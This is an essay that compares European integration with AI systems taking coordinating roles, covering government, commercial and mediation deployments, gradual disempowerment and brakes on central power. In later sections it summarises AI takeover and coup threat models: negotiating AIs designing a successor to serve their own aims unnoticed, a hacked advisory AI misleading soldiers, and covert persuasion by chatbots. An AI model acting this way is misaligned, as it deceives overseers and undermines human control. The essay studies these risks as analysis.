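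Prussia won, annexed Hanover and some other states, and put the rest of northern Germany into a federation that it dominated. In 1867 it threatened to end the customs union, which forced the southern states to accept a customs parliament with majority voting. When southerners elected their members the next year, voters in Württemberg elected no supporters of union with Prussia. The southern states joined the German Empire only during the war against France in 1870 and 1871.

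The customs union gave Prussia power over its partners because they depended on the union. In the 1860s they accepted a trade treaty between Prussia and France that Austria opposed, because Prussia would otherwise have refused to renew the union. But this dependence did not give Prussia control over their foreign policy and armies, which it gained through war.

The political scientist Joseph Parent argues in *Uniting States* that states almost never merge by choice unless they face a grave outside threat and cannot protect themselves any other way. The threat must be "optimally intense, indefinite, and symmetrically shared" (quoted in Schwartz, *Domestic Politics as an Explanation for Voluntary Union*), meaning that it is serious, has no end in sight, and is about equally dangerous to every member. Parent tests this argument on the United States, Switzerland, Sweden and Norway, Gran Colombia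 (a South American union of the 1820s), and Europe.

The defence community fits Parent's argument. The plan appeared when a Soviet attack seemed possible and failed once the danger had receded and France could rely on American protection through NATO. Gran Colombia is another plausible case, since it formed during the wars of independence against Spain and broke up within a few years of victory.

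Schwartz objects that Parent left out the United Arab Republic, the union of Egypt and Syria that began in 1958. Syrian politicians and officers sought it partly because they feared their rivals at home, especially the communists. That suggests domestic politics can produce a union without a shared outside threat. But Syrian officers pulled their country out in 1961, so the case is weaker evidence against the claim that unions *last* only if they face a serious threat.

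Parent's argument is about states that merge completely. Central power over a single field needs no such threat. Governments gave the European Central Bank control of their money as the Cold War was ending. His theory therefore makes a European federal state look unlikely, but it does little to rule out powerful central bodies that each control one subject.

### Conditions for growth and stagnation

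The breadth of the founding agreement has the best evidence, because Hooghe and colleagues tested it on dozens of organisations. The evidence for the other conditions comes from a handful of cases that differ in many ways at once.

One factor is whether a new step needs fresh consent. The French Assembly could stop the defence treaty, and French and Dutch voters could stop the constitution, because neither text could take effect without approval. None of these votes took away a power that the central institutions already had. The Court of Justice could claim that European law takes precedence over national law, and the European Central Bank could buy bonds, without the approval of any parliament or electorate.

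Integration also depends on what happens to governments that refuse it. France could reject a European army in 1954 and still keep its coal and steel agreement and its alliance with the United States. Euro governments had no such fallback in 2012, which helps to explain why their crisis produced more central authority than the Schengen crisis. An incomplete arrangement is most likely to grow when it harms its members in ways they cannot easily escape.

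High costs of leaving are not enough to hold a union together, however. The East African Community broke up even though its members had to divide a railway and an airline. Its three presidents could not hold a meeting, and no court or central bank had the authority to keep the Community going without them. The euro governments also quarrelled bitterly, but they kept meeting, and their central bank could act while they argued.

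Members must also believe they are getting a reasonable share. Honduras and Tanzania came to think their neighbours were growing at their expense. In western Europe, the farm policy compensated France for opening its market to German industry, and later funds for poorer regions helped win over the southern members. Such payments can keep a union together, but they also create groups that depend on the centre and will resist any attempt to reduce its powers.

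## Which coordinating roles are AI systems taking on?

Anyone could look up the powers of the European Central Bank and the East African Community in their treaties. AI systems seldom have such a document, and a press release about a system may describe what its owners hope it will do in two years. People can therefore easily overrate a chatbot with an impressive title and overlook a routine program that settles thousands of cases a day.

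A better guide is what happens to the system's output. Take the ports that let an AI system allocate berths. The system could have any of four levels of authority:

1. It advises. A harbour master reads its suggestions and writes the schedule.
2. It decides subject to review. The system writes the schedule, which takes effect once a harbour master approves it.
3. It decides with review only on appeal. The schedule takes effect without approval, and a harbour master looks at it only if a shipping company complains.
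4. It decides and enforces. The system also controls the dock gates, so a ship without a slot can't get in, though its owner may be able to complain afterwards.

This scale measures the depth of a single role, so we also need to ask how many roles the same system or supplier has.

The official level may understate how much the system decides. A harbour master who has to approve 400 schedules in an eight-hour day has 72 seconds for each, and will probably approve nearly all of them. Uber said its staff reviewed decisions to close the accounts of drivers it suspected of fraud, but in 2023 an Amsterdam appeal court found that the staff's part in some of these decisions was little more than symbolic.

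Suppliers also have a legal reason to describe a system as advisory. Brojka (2026) explains in *AI in Public Procurement in Albania* that the European Union's AI Act can exempt a system from its "high-risk" rules if the system performs a narrow procedural task or prepares work that a person later reviews.

### Albania's AI minister

In September 2025 the Albanian prime minister, Edi Rama, announced that an AI system called Diella would join his cabinet and oversee public procurement. Until then Diella had been an assistant on the government's website for public services. Rama promised that public tenders would become completely free of corruption.

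DW's *Edi Rama wants you to trust Diella, Albania's AI minister* (2025) reports that the presidential decree approving the cabinet did not list Diella as a member and gave Rama responsibility for "the establishment and functioning of the virtual minister". Albania's constitution requires ministers to be natural persons. A month after the announcement, DW found that Diella was still giving simple answers to users of the website and found no evidence that it made decisions.

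According to Brojka, 2024 amendments to the procurement law let AI systems help draft requests for bids, support electronic auctions and monitor whether suppliers fulfil their contracts. They also let a system freeze or unfreeze a tender automatically, depending on the response to a complaint. This last task could give a system real authority if it judged the complaint itself, but little if it only carried out an official's ruling. The amendments don't say who would be liable for errors, and the state IT agency had not answered Brojka's questions about this by May 2026. She understood that the agency would buy a different system for procurement, so Diella may never take on the procurement role that made it famous.

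Tirfax News reported that Rama had also promised AI would power 95 per cent of the procurement process by 2026. In October 2026 the economy minister, Delina Ibrahimaj, was still speaking of a start that autumn, according to Abc News' *Fondet do gjurmohen nga tenderi te fiskalizimi*. *Inteligjenca artificiale në prokurimet publike, ministrja Ibrahimaj*, an undated notice from the government's Media and Information Agency, gives her target as the autumn of the following year.

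On 17 November 2026 Rama presented a new model of centralised procurement. Koha Jonë's *Rama prezanton sistemin e ri të prokurimeve* (2026) reports that AI will analyse risks, and 24 Orë's *Prokurimet publike me asistent të ri virtual* adds that a second virtual assistant, Gjoni, will join Diella, Albania's AI minister. The Media and Information Agency's *Modeli i ri i Prokurimit të Përqendruar* states that technology will support every stage but people will keep making the decisions. Diella therefore belongs on the lowest level of the scale, and much of its advisory work in procurement has not yet begun.

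The new model concentrates power in a body run by people. A central purchasing operator will plan and make purchases for the ministries, and Rama is encouraging local governments to use it too. Whoever runs the operator will influence far more contracts than any single ministry did.

Human control of the software is also a problem. Pérez (2026), in *Ministra albanesa creada con IA para combatir la corrupción*, reports that the state IT agency built Diella with technology from Microsoft and OpenAI. By September 2026 that agency was under investigation over alleged bid-rigging, according to ABC Color's *Escándalo de corrupción salpica a Diella, la ministra creada con IA* (2026). An official who can change the software could make a favoured company's bid look safe. Brojka points out that even without tampering, a system trained on past tenders will learn to favour companies that won through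 hidden corruption, and would then make their success look impartial.

The government has also adopted AI tools to translate EU law and bring Albanian law into line with it. *Albania makes history with AI cabinet member*, a briefing by the law firm McCarthy Tétrault, describes a plan for 83 more assistants by the end of 2026. They would serve individual members of parliament by recording debates, summarising what members had missed and suggesting replies. Rama's party won the same number of seats, out of 140, in 2025. All of this is advice, but if it came from one supplier, that supplier would have some influence over how the government writes laws, how parliament debates them and how citizens learn about them.

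### Lawmaking, office work and benefits elsewhere

In April 2025 the cabinet of the United Arab Emirates approved a Regulatory Intelligence Office that would use AI to help write and amend laws. The government planned to link the country's laws to court rulings and public service data, so that a system could track each law's effects and suggest changes. It expected this to make lawmaking up to 70 per cent faster. It later announced that a "National AI System" would become an advisory member of the cabinet in January 2026.

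Formally, these systems only advise, because ministers and rulers still have to approve and issue every law. But the country has no elected parliament that can reject a law, so the people who check the AI system's drafts belong to the same executive that wants laws written faster.

Japan and Singapore have AI platforms for civil servants. Japan's Digital Agency built Gennai, which its staff began using in 2025, and planned to extend it to other ministries in 2026. Singapore's public officers have a chatbot called Pair and a tool called AIBots for making their own assistants. Officials use these tools mostly to search, summarise and draft, so making them available across government does not create a central authority. Gennai also offers models from more than one supplier, which makes each model easier to replace.

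In procurement, most AI systems worldwide also help officials rather than replace them. Brojka cites a 2025 count by the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, in which 54 per cent of the AI models supported planning before a tender and 31 per cent supported the tender itself. Brazil's federal auditors, for instance, use a system called Alice to look for signs of fraud.

Benefits agencies have delegated more. From 2016 Australia's welfare agency used a program, later known as Robodebt, to compare benefit payments with tax records. The program spread a person's annual earnings evenly over the year, so someone who earned A$26,000 in six months and then lost their job seemed to have earned A$1,000 every fortnight, including the fortnights when they were out of work and claiming benefits. The agency then demanded money back unless the person could prove the figure wrong.

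Decisions by Robodebt, Australia's automated welfare debt scheme, were reviewed only on appeal, and it issued unlawful demands to more than 400,000 people before the government abandoned it in 2020. It used no machine learning and simply averaged people's income. A system's authority depends on what officials let it do, so a very simple program can have more authority than a very capable model.

Dutch authorities also withdrew systems that had discriminated among social benefit claimants. Brojka attributes this to the authorities' ability to find out how the systems had reached their results. In both countries the government could still run its benefits system without the program, so it could withdraw the program once courts and politicians turned against it.

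### Agents that bargain, buy and pay

Companies have less need to explain their decisions to the public, and some have gone further up the scale. In 2021, Walmart's Canadian division tested a chatbot from the company Pactum on 89 suppliers. Walmart's buyers set limits on prices and payment terms, and the chatbot negotiated within them. Remko Van Hoek and colleagues reported in *Harvard Business Review* (2022) that it reached agreement with 64 per cent of the suppliers, against a target of 20 per cent. Walmart then extended the system to other countries.

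A limit set in advance caps the damage from any one deal, but without a review afterwards, nobody may notice if the system makes a thousand slightly bad deals.

Some older systems have more authority than any of these negotiators. Ride-hailing companies use algorithms to match drivers with passengers and set fares. Banks automatically block payments that look fraudulent, and social media companies automatically remove posts. These systems make and enforce decisions that coordinate millions of people, though each usually does so for one company in one field.

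AI agents, which carry out tasks for a user over many steps, need common rules to deal with other companies' systems, as national post offices did. Anthropic published the Model Context Protocol in 2024 to connect AI models to outside data and tools. Google followed in 2025 with Agent2Agent, which lets agents describe their abilities and pass tasks to one another. Both companies later handed their protocols to the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that looks after shared software. OpenAI and the payments company Stripe wrote the Agentic Commerce Protocol for purchases through a chatbot.

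Google's Agent Payments Protocol, also from 2025, shows how easily a user can move an agent from one level of authority to another. It uses digitally signed "mandates" to prove what a buyer has agreed to. Suppose a hotel manager wants 50 towels. If she signs for the exact basket the agent has found, the agent acts subject to review. She can instead sign an instruction beforehand to buy 50 towels as soon as the price falls to €6, for at most €300 in total. The agent can then choose a seller and pay without her reviewing the purchase first.

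A common protocol gives no agent authority over anyone. It can even protect users, since a hotel can more easily replace an agent that uses the same protocol as others. But an open protocol doesn't guarantee many suppliers. For example, a few companies handle most people's inboxes even though email uses open protocols.

### Mediation and arbitration

The best-known experiment in AI mediation is the Habermas Machine, named after the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas. Michael Henry Tessler, Michiel Bakker and colleagues at Google DeepMind published the results in *Science* in October 2024. More than 5,000 people in Britain took part, mostly in small groups that discussed divisive questions such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.

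Each participant first wrote an opinion in private. A language model drafted several statements that might express the group's common view, and a second model predicted how each member would rank them. The system combined the predicted rankings as if they were votes and showed the group the winning statement. Participants then criticised it, and the system produced a revised version.

Participants preferred the machine's statements to those of human mediators 56 per cent of the time. Agreement within groups also rose afterwards, by about eight percentage points on average. An online citizens' assembly of 200 people chosen to resemble the British population produced similar results.

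These results show that even a 2024 language model could write a fair summary of a disagreement. They are much weaker evidence about bargaining, because the participants had nothing to lose. A farmer may accept a well-written statement about water use and still refuse to give up any water. The participants could also ignore what the system wrote, so it only advised them.

Others have since used AI in real consultations. In early 2025 nearly 8,000 residents of Bowling Green, Kentucky, and the surrounding county suggested and voted on ideas for the area's future, and software from Google's subsidiary Jigsaw sorted and summarised the results for local leaders.

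AI has taken on a larger role in arbitration. In November 2025, the American Arbitration Association, a private body that settles disputes outside the courts, introduced an AI arbitrator for construction cases that depend only on documents. Both sides must agree to use it. The system assesses the claims and drafts a decision, but a human arbitrator must approve the decision before it becomes binding.

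### Forethought's six proposals

In *Sketches of some defense-favoured coordination tech*, Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, proposes six coordination technologies that might come next and is fairly open about the obstacles to them.

| Technology | What the system would do | Authority in the sketch | Gaps that Forethought admits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast facilitation | Interview up to 300 people in private, map their disagreements and propose a decision | Advises | Users might lie or slip the system hidden instructions |
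| Automated negotiation | Bargain for each party through a neutral mediator | Decides subject to review | Security is too weak for high stakes, and an agent may please its user instead of serving them |
| Arbitration | Gather evidence, give a ruling and move the money | Decides and enforces, with appeals | Judgement, conflicting evidence about physical events, and proof of neutrality |
| Background networking | Search private profiles for people who could trade or work together | Mostly advises | Open data invites surveillance, while secret data could help criminals collude |
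| Structured transparency | Compare an institution's records with its public claims | Advises | Institutions could falsify records, and false alarms could ruin reputations |
| Confidential monitoring | Inspect one party's secrets and tell another whether it is keeping a deal | Advises | Very high reliability, and ways to detect faked data |

Better models also won't remove the incentive to lie in automated negotiation. Suppose a seller would accept anything over 80 for a machine and a buyer would pay up to 100. If both tell the mediator the truth, it proposes the midpoint, 90. But if the seller claims to need at least 95, the price rises to 97.50. If the buyer also lies and claims a maximum of 85, the mediator finds no possible deal, even though both sides wanted one. Forethought accepts that no design can remove every such incentive without giving up many good deals, and hopes to make lying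 rarely worthwhile.

The arbitration proposal would give AI systems the most authority. Parties would agree in advance to send disputes to an AI arbitrator, which could release or withhold money held in escrow. The loser could pay a small fee for an automated review and a larger one for a human auditor, and could ultimately go to court. Forethought expects people to need human appeals only rarely. Rare appeals might mean that the rulings were good, but losers might also give up because an appeal would cost more than the sum in dispute.

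Newer models have probably narrowed the gap in judgement since Forethought wrote about it. Neutrality is harder to achieve, because a losing party whose opponent chose the supplier has no more reason to trust a capable arbitrator than a less capable one.

A confidential monitoring system could in practice decide whether an arms agreement survives, even though it seems to rank low on the scale because its official role is only to write an advisory report. In the sketch, the auditor deletes the secret data afterwards. If the report accused a country of breaking the agreement, the other side could not check the evidence and would have to either trust the report or ignore it.

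Forethought thinks the benefits of some versions outweigh the risks, though it warns that better coordination could also help companies fix prices or a small group plan a coup. It also sketches tools for analysing proposed rules.

### Who can take the role back

The deployed cases differ in who gave the system its role and who could end it.

| System | Authority | Who granted the role | Who can revoke it | Does the supplier serve other fields? |
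|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diella, Albania | Advises | The prime minister | The prime minister | Yes: Microsoft and OpenAI |
| Gennai, Japan | Advises | The Digital Agency | The Digital Agency | Yes, but it uses several |
| Robodebt, Australia (ended) | Decided, with review on appeal | The government | The government, which did so after legal challenges | No: the agency's own program |
| Walmart's negotiator | Decides within set limits | Walmart | Walmart | Yes: Pactum negotiates for other companies |
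| AI arbitrator for construction | Decides subject to review | Both parties, by agreement | The Association, or both parties together | Unclear |
| Agent with a signed instruction to pay | Decides and enforces within set limits | The buyer | The buyer, until the agent pays | Often |
| Ride-hailing dispatch | Decides and enforces | The company | The company | Usually the company's own system |

In each case whoever granted the role can legally end it, whereas a euro government cannot legally end the European Central Bank's role. But the people the system affects often have no such right. A driver can stop working for a ride-hailing company but can't make it change its algorithm, and an Australian on benefits could not choose a different welfare agency.

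The same few suppliers also appear in very different fields. OpenAI's technology is part of Diella, Japanese officials can use its models through Gennai, and the company co-wrote a shopping protocol. This reach doesn't mean that one system governs all three fields, because each customer decided separately what to delegate and can decide separately to stop. The suppliers' reach would matter more if a single update or change in terms altered the advice in all these fields at once.

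Public information is poorest on the points that matter most for control. Governments and companies announce that a person reviews an AI system's output, but they seldom publish how often that person overrules it. We could be fairly confident that reviewers who changed one decision in ten were reading them, but a rate of one in ten thousand could mean either that the system is nearly perfect or that the reviewers have stopped looking. There is also little evidence about whether an organisation could still do the work by hand, how long it would take to switch suppliers, or which version of a model produced a particular decision. We can therefore tell who has the right to withdraw a system, but not whether the organisation could keep working if they did.

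## Could spillover operate through AI systems?

Most AI systems now in use do one job for one customer. For spillover to occur, that job would have to create pressure to give the same system, or the same supplier, another job. The European evidence supports extending Haas and Lindberg's theory to AI, but only by analogy.

### How the three kinds of spillover might translate

Suppose the freight companies, railways and ports of one country let a single AI system schedule their lorries, trains and cranes.

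Functional spillover would occur because the system's work depends on other sectors. Without data on which containers customs officers will open, the system would send lorries too early and they would have to wait. Customs data would improve its schedules, and so would forecasts of when there will be enough electricity to charge the lorries. People who want faster freight would then have a reason to connect customs and the power grid to the system, just as governments that wanted a common market in coal had a reason to agree on railway rates.

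Political spillover would work through people who reorganise their work around the system. A freight company that trusts the system's schedules may dismiss its own planners and promise delivery within a two-hour window. If customs queues then make it miss a tenth of its deliveries, it has a reason to press customs to join the system that it didn't have when it promised delivery "this week". Port officials may also start taking their problems to the supplier instead of the transport ministry. That would be the shift in expectations that Lindberg looked for, and a researcher could measure it by counting the complaints sent to each.

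Cultivated spillover would come from the supplier or the system. The Commission's staff wanted more powers for the Commission, while a supplier has the simpler motive of selling more. The supplier could also offer package deals, such as a free year for the customs service if the grid operator signs up too. The system might propose extensions without anything like a wish for power. For example, if a manager asks it how to reduce delays, and customs queues cause most of them, the accurate answer is to connect customs to the system.

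### From freight to emergencies

Suppose an average container takes ten hours to get from the ship to the warehouse: four hours of travel, one hour of waiting for a lorry and five hours in the customs queue. Better freight scheduling can save little more than the hour spent waiting for a lorry, so everyone starts to focus on customs.

The customs service could respond by publishing its inspection times in a standard format. This would give the freight system the data it needs without giving it new authority. The system would gain authority only if the data were not enough, perhaps because the best inspection times and the best lorry schedule depend on each other. Customs might then let the system assign the times. Letting it choose which containers to open would be a much larger step, because a system whose owners judge it on speed would do best by opening very few.

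Energy comes next. Two hundred electric lorries that charge at 300 kilowatts each draw 60 megawatts, so if the local grid can spare only 40, a third of them have to wait. The grid operator could raise the price of electricity at busy times, and the freight system could then charge more lorries at night. Control would pass to the freight system only if prices worked too slowly and the operator came to trust the system's plan for the whole area, including homes and factories, more than its own. The energy regulator would also have to allow it.

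Then a flood cuts two motorways and a power line. Within hours, ministers must decide which hospitals, food depots and factories get fuel, lorries and electricity first, and one system holds the current figures for all three. Ministers might let it allocate supplies for 72 hours, a role they would never have approved in normal times. This would happen only if the government's own emergency planners had gone or couldn't combine the figures in time. The role would become permanent only if ministers also failed to take it back when the water receded. By this point the system would be making political choices, such as whether a town's homes or its largest employer should lose power first.

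If each of the three extensions had a 60 per cent chance of following the one before, all three would happen only about 22 per cent of the time. The system could also gain access to data at every step without gaining any authority, so anyone judging by a map of its data connections would overestimate how much control had passed to it.

### What is different about software

Some features of AI would make such a chain easier than the European one. The High Authority's officials knew about coal and steel, so the Community needed other experts to run a farm policy. A general-purpose model that plans freight can already read a customs declaration. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) points out that human expertise takes years of training and cannot be copied directly, whereas copying an AI system takes only computing power. Entering a new field could therefore take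 a contract and a data connection instead of a treaty that six parliaments must ratify.

Competition could add to the pressure. Kulveit and colleagues expect firms that keep strict human oversight to lose business to firms that don't. If one port's checks add an hour to each ship's stay and a rival port drops them, the careful port loses traffic even if its managers think the checks are worth having. People may also stop training for work that they expect machines to take over. A customs service that expects automation in five years may stop hiring now, and by then it will have too few staff to refuse automation.

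But generality also works against concentration. If any capable model can do customs work, the customs service can choose a different supplier from the one the ports use. A single supplier would win every field only if something else linked the fields, such as exclusive data, a large discount or the difficulty of connecting two systems.

AI may even reduce the need for a centre. In *Gradual Paths to Collective Flourishing*, Ammann expects AI to dramatically cut transaction costs, which are the costs of finding a partner, working out what each side wants, bargaining, and checking that everyone keeps the deal, because an AI representative can put far more effort into a negotiation than a person can. A steel mill in the 1950s could hardly bargain over the freight rate for every wagon of coal, which made a common rule attractive, but an AI agent could do so every morning. Freight, customs and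 energy could likewise stay under separate systems that exchange offers through an open protocol, an arrangement closer to Mitrany's separate agencies than to the Commission.

Easier bargaining has its limits. If only one railway crosses the border, the mill's agent can still end up paying the surcharge, however long it negotiates. Ammann's proposal also relies on shared infrastructure that lets the parties trust one another, including tamper-evident sensors and ways to verify what a computer has done. Whoever maintained that infrastructure would have some central power, though less than a body that made the decisions itself.

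### Losing control without a centre

Kulveit and colleagues' main argument, which they call gradual disempowerment, doesn't depend on any single system or supplier. They observe that economies, cultures and states mostly give people at least some of what they want, and ask why. Part of the answer is deliberate control, such as voting, strikes and boycotts. They think it may matter more that these institutions can't work without people, although this is less visible. Even a dictatorship needs people to staff its police.

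In the economy, people earn money by working, and firms decide what to make based on what people buy. In the United States, consumer spending is about 70 per cent of national output, and about 60 per cent of output goes to labour. If machines did most of the work, labour's share would go to the machines' owners unless governments redistributed it, and firms would have less reason to make what ordinary people want. In culture, beliefs and ideologies have always needed people to spread them, so an idea that ruined its followers tended to disappear with them. AI systems could keep such an idea in circulation.

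States have extended education and political rights partly because they needed skilled workers, taxes and willing soldiers. Kulveit and colleagues compare a state that lived off AI profits to a "rentier state", which lives off income such as oil revenue and has less reason to listen to its citizens.

Losses in one of these areas can cause losses in the others. Companies that earn more from AI can spend more on lobbying against its regulation. Remedies can also backfire. If a government taxes AI companies and pays every citizen an income, people can afford what they need, but they depend for their income on a government that no longer needs them. All of this can happen without anyone seizing power, even if each AI system does exactly what its owner asked.

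Kulveit and colleagues may underrate formal rights. Pensioners do little paid work, yet democratic governments spend heavily on them, partly because they vote. Norway remained a democracy after it grew rich from oil. These examples are only partly reassuring, since pensioners live among workers who expect to grow old, and Norway was a well-established democracy before it found oil. Still, they suggest that people could keep some power after their labour stopped mattering, provided they already had working elections.

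*Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance* (Sahoo, 2026) simulates a feedback loop that also matters for spillover. Officials who hand decisions to AI get less practice at making them, which makes handing over the next one look more sensible. In the simulation, human capacity falls beyond recovery in 15 to 20 years, or in 25 to 35 if governments adopt standard protections such as procedures for contesting decisions. Nobody has measured how fast officials lose these skills, so these timescales are illustrative, not forecasts.

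Ammann distinguishes this kind of loss, in which competition dissolves people's collective ability to steer the future, from domination by one actor who seizes that ability. Gradual disempowerment does not depend on one of the argument's four premises, that the steps accumulate in one centre.

| | Spillover to one centre | Diffuse loss | Seizure |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the freight example | One system runs freight, customs and power | Dozens of separate systems run them, and no office can work without its own | A few people take over a system and use it against the government |
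| Who ends up in control | The supplier, or whoever can give it orders | Nobody in particular | The people who took over |
| Does anyone have to intend it? | No, though the supplier may push for it | No | Yes |

Expert surveys don't separate these dangers well. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports how 272 experts rated 24 risks in late 2025. They placed power centralisation among the five most severe, and gave it more than a 10 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe within five years even if governments and companies took practical precautions. But a loss of $100 billion was enough to count as a catastrophe, and Hurricane Katrina cost more than that. The ratings also don't show whether the experts were thinking of a coup, a monopoly or a slow build-up.

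### Could a system talk officials into the next step?

Cultivated spillover requires someone to promote the next step successfully. Two studies from 2026 measured how well AI systems persuade people, and their results seem to conflict.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with human persuaders in nearly 19,000 text conversations. The humans included 56 elite competitive debaters, four of them world champions, who chose the issues they expected to argue best and had three weeks' notice. Compared with a neutral chat, a conversation with a debater raised people's agreement with a policy by 8.3 points out of 100, and the AI systems raised it by 4.6 points more than the debaters did. In a separate test, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Professional canvassers raised the average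 gift by about 7 pence, and an AI system raised it by 21.

The AI systems' advantage seems to come from the amount of information they supply. Their replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the debaters' averaged 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited an AI system to human length and speed, it only tied with debaters who had practised against it. Inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones, and participants could hardly tell them apart.

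In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested something closer to everyday use. They gave 3,160 American voters a chatbot to use as they liked. For one group, they secretly instructed it to argue against each user's view of universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, whenever the subject fitted the conversation. Eight weeks of this shifted support for a payment of $1,500 a month by about 1 percentage point, an effect too small to distinguish from chance. A single conversation in which the chatbot argued openly shifted support in another group by 21 points.

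The secret argument had few chances to work, because the chatbot raised the subject in only about 3.4 per cent of conversations and four in ten users never encountered it. Users whose conversations offered more openings heard the argument more than twice as often but were no more persuaded, perhaps because a passing remark is much less persuasive than a sustained argument. Users also rated the chatbot as slightly more biased than the control group did and were slightly less willing to keep using it.

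The two studies are compatible because both found that open persuasion works. Velez and colleagues add that ordinary use offers few occasions for it, but a freight office probably offers many more. Their chatbot had to bring basic income into conversations about other things. A port manager, however, asks the freight system about delays every day, and the system could openly answer with a detailed case for connecting customs.

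Slow decisions also help protect large organisations. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted their participants again five to ten months later, the AI systems' effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9. A ministry that takes a year to approve a contract will also have heard from rival suppliers, trade unions and its own lawyers. A short-lived effect matters more if one manager can sign a contract immediately and the contract is hard to leave. Both studies recruited members of the public, so neither shows how officials respond to advice about their own work.

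A supplier could also influence officials by leaving out information. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that companies may gain power by deciding which positions their models will argue for. A freight system that never mentioned a rival's customs software would affect officials' choice without persuading anyone. Velez and colleagues think outside auditors could detect covert persuasion by checking whether a chatbot's answers to the same questions change. Auditors could similarly test a freight system by asking it to compare suppliers.

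### Treaties that an AI system enforces

Central control could also come from one deliberate agreement. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2014) considers "unification by treaty" in a world that already has several competing superintelligent systems. Such a treaty could prevent wars and arms races, delay new kinds of AI until people had tested them thoroughly, and set worldwide rules, including a guaranteed standard of living.

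This is closer to the plans of the world federalists than to functional integration, since the parties would openly choose common rules on many subjects at once. But Bostrom adds that a guaranteed standard of living would require some form of population control. That is a small case of functional spillover. Suppose a fund pays 100 digital minds 1 unit each, and their owners then make 900 copies. The fund must either cut each payment to a tenth of a unit or find ten times the money, so whoever guarantees the income needs some control over the copying.

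Such a treaty also needs a way to make everyone comply. AI 2027, a scenario the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, describes an AI system doing this. The United States and China let their AI systems negotiate a peace deal, then agree to replace both systems with a jointly designed successor that will enforce the deal. New chips that run only the successor gradually replace the old ones. In one ending, the negotiating systems design the successor to serve their own aims. The two governments don't find out in time, because they rely on the same systems for advice.

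These thought experiments show a weakness in mutual consent, though they aren't evidence that such a treaty is likely. Each government has a strong reason to check that the new system doesn't favour the other, but the system could pass both checks and still serve neither government. Neither could withdraw once all the old chips were gone.

### Who could exploit an accumulated position

People can build up a powerful system with good intentions and leave it to someone who lacks them. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) examines how a small group could seize a state using AI that outperforms top human experts at strategy, weapons design and hacking. Today even a dictator needs soldiers, officials and workers, any of whom may refuse an order. A leader could replace them with AI systems that obey only one person. A company's executives could build secret loyalties into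 the systems they sell, or keep the most capable AI for themselves.

One of Davidson and colleagues' scenarios is especially relevant to coordinating roles. Several companies supply a country's armed forces with AI for strategic advice, but most personnel use the same system because it is the best. A few officers hack it and use it to advise everyone that a coup has broad support and has already succeeded. They then occupy the main government buildings, and the rest of the military offers no serious opposition.

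The system in this scenario only gave advice, which is the lowest level of authority, and nobody had decided to make it central. It mattered because everyone consulted it, and soldiers decide whether to resist a coup partly by guessing what other soldiers will do. Very small forces have succeeded when others stood aside, as in 1967, when 60 troops overthrew the president of Dahomey, now Benin.

In the freight example, emergency allocation would be the most dangerous role to lose control of. Someone who could direct fuel, transport and electricity might cut off an opponent's region or strand the police, and blame the disruption on the flood. They could do this without having planned it when the ports first signed up. Davidson and colleagues also expect governments to deploy AI with less scrutiny in a crisis, which is when the freight system gets this role.

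Davidson and colleagues mention a route that might involve no crime, which they call "outgrowing the state". If an AI company produces 5 per cent of a country's output and grows by 40 per cent a year while the rest of the economy grows by 3 per cent, it will produce more than half of the country's output after ten years. This could happen only if its rivals failed to catch up and the government failed to break it up or tax it heavily, and they make no claim about how plausible that is.

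### Do organisations change too slowly?

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) agree that AI can transform society, but they expect the pace to depend more on how quickly people and organisations change than on progress in AI itself. Narayanan and Kapoor made this case earlier in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), where they compare AI to electricity and the internet and argue that adoption lags decades behind invention in fields where mistakes endanger people.

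If they are right, the extension from freight to customs could take many years. A customs service might have to change its laws, staff agreements and liability rules before an outside system could assign inspections, and a better model would not make a parliament vote sooner. Albania's slow progress with its AI minister fits this view. Delay also gives people time to notice problems and to find another supplier.

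But spillover can work slowly. In Europe, 41 years passed between the coal and steel treaty and the agreement on a common currency. A customs service that needs five years to adopt a system may need just as long to replace it, because the same friction can delay both. Some organisations also move quickly when the software is simple and the people it affects have little say, as Australia's welfare agency did with Robodebt.

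Kapoor and colleagues want serious reform of institutions even if change is slow, and they call resilience the most neglected part of managing AI's risks. For the ports, resilience might mean spending a week each year practising without the freight system.

Emergencies are the main difficulty for the slow-adoption view. Euro-area governments gave up supervision of their largest banks only when the currency was in danger, and then they agreed quickly. If ordinary change is as slow as Kapoor and colleagues expect, most requests to extend an AI system's role should take governments years to decide, and many should result in shared data but no new authority. The largest transfers of control would then be those that governments permit during a flood, a war or a financial panic and don't reverse afterwards.

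## Would the brakes that worked in Europe work on AI systems?

Five things have slowed the growth of central authority in Europe: the need for parliaments' consent, courts, the option of leaving, public opposition, and the centre's need for people to carry out its decisions. The plan for a European army in the 1950s, for example, needed the consent of six parliaments, whereas a ministry usually needs only a budget and a signature to adopt an AI system.

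### How each brake would apply

In the freight example, the ports, the customs service and the grid operator would each sign their own contract, so each could refuse to join. But nobody could veto the system's total reach, and the people it affected might have no vote on any of the contracts. A legislature could give itself that power, for instance by requiring its approval before any system makes decisions that no official reviews first.

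If contracts above €10 million needed approval, an agency could avoid the rule by signing three for €4 million each. A supplier could also add functions to a product the customs service already uses, until a contract for "scheduling support" covers choosing which containers to open. The EU entered defence in a similar way, by using powers over industry that governments had already granted it.

Courts have already restrained automated systems. Legal challenges helped to end Robodebt, Australia's welfare debt scheme, though only after about four years. Judges also need to know how a system reached its decision, which its developer may refuse to disclose. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (Rost, 2026) discusses a 2016 case in which the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consult COMPAS, a program that estimates whether an offender will commit another crime. COMPAS was a simple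 statistical model, but its developer treated the method as a trade secret. The court required warnings about the program's limits and did not let the program determine a sentence, but the court could not make the company reveal the method.

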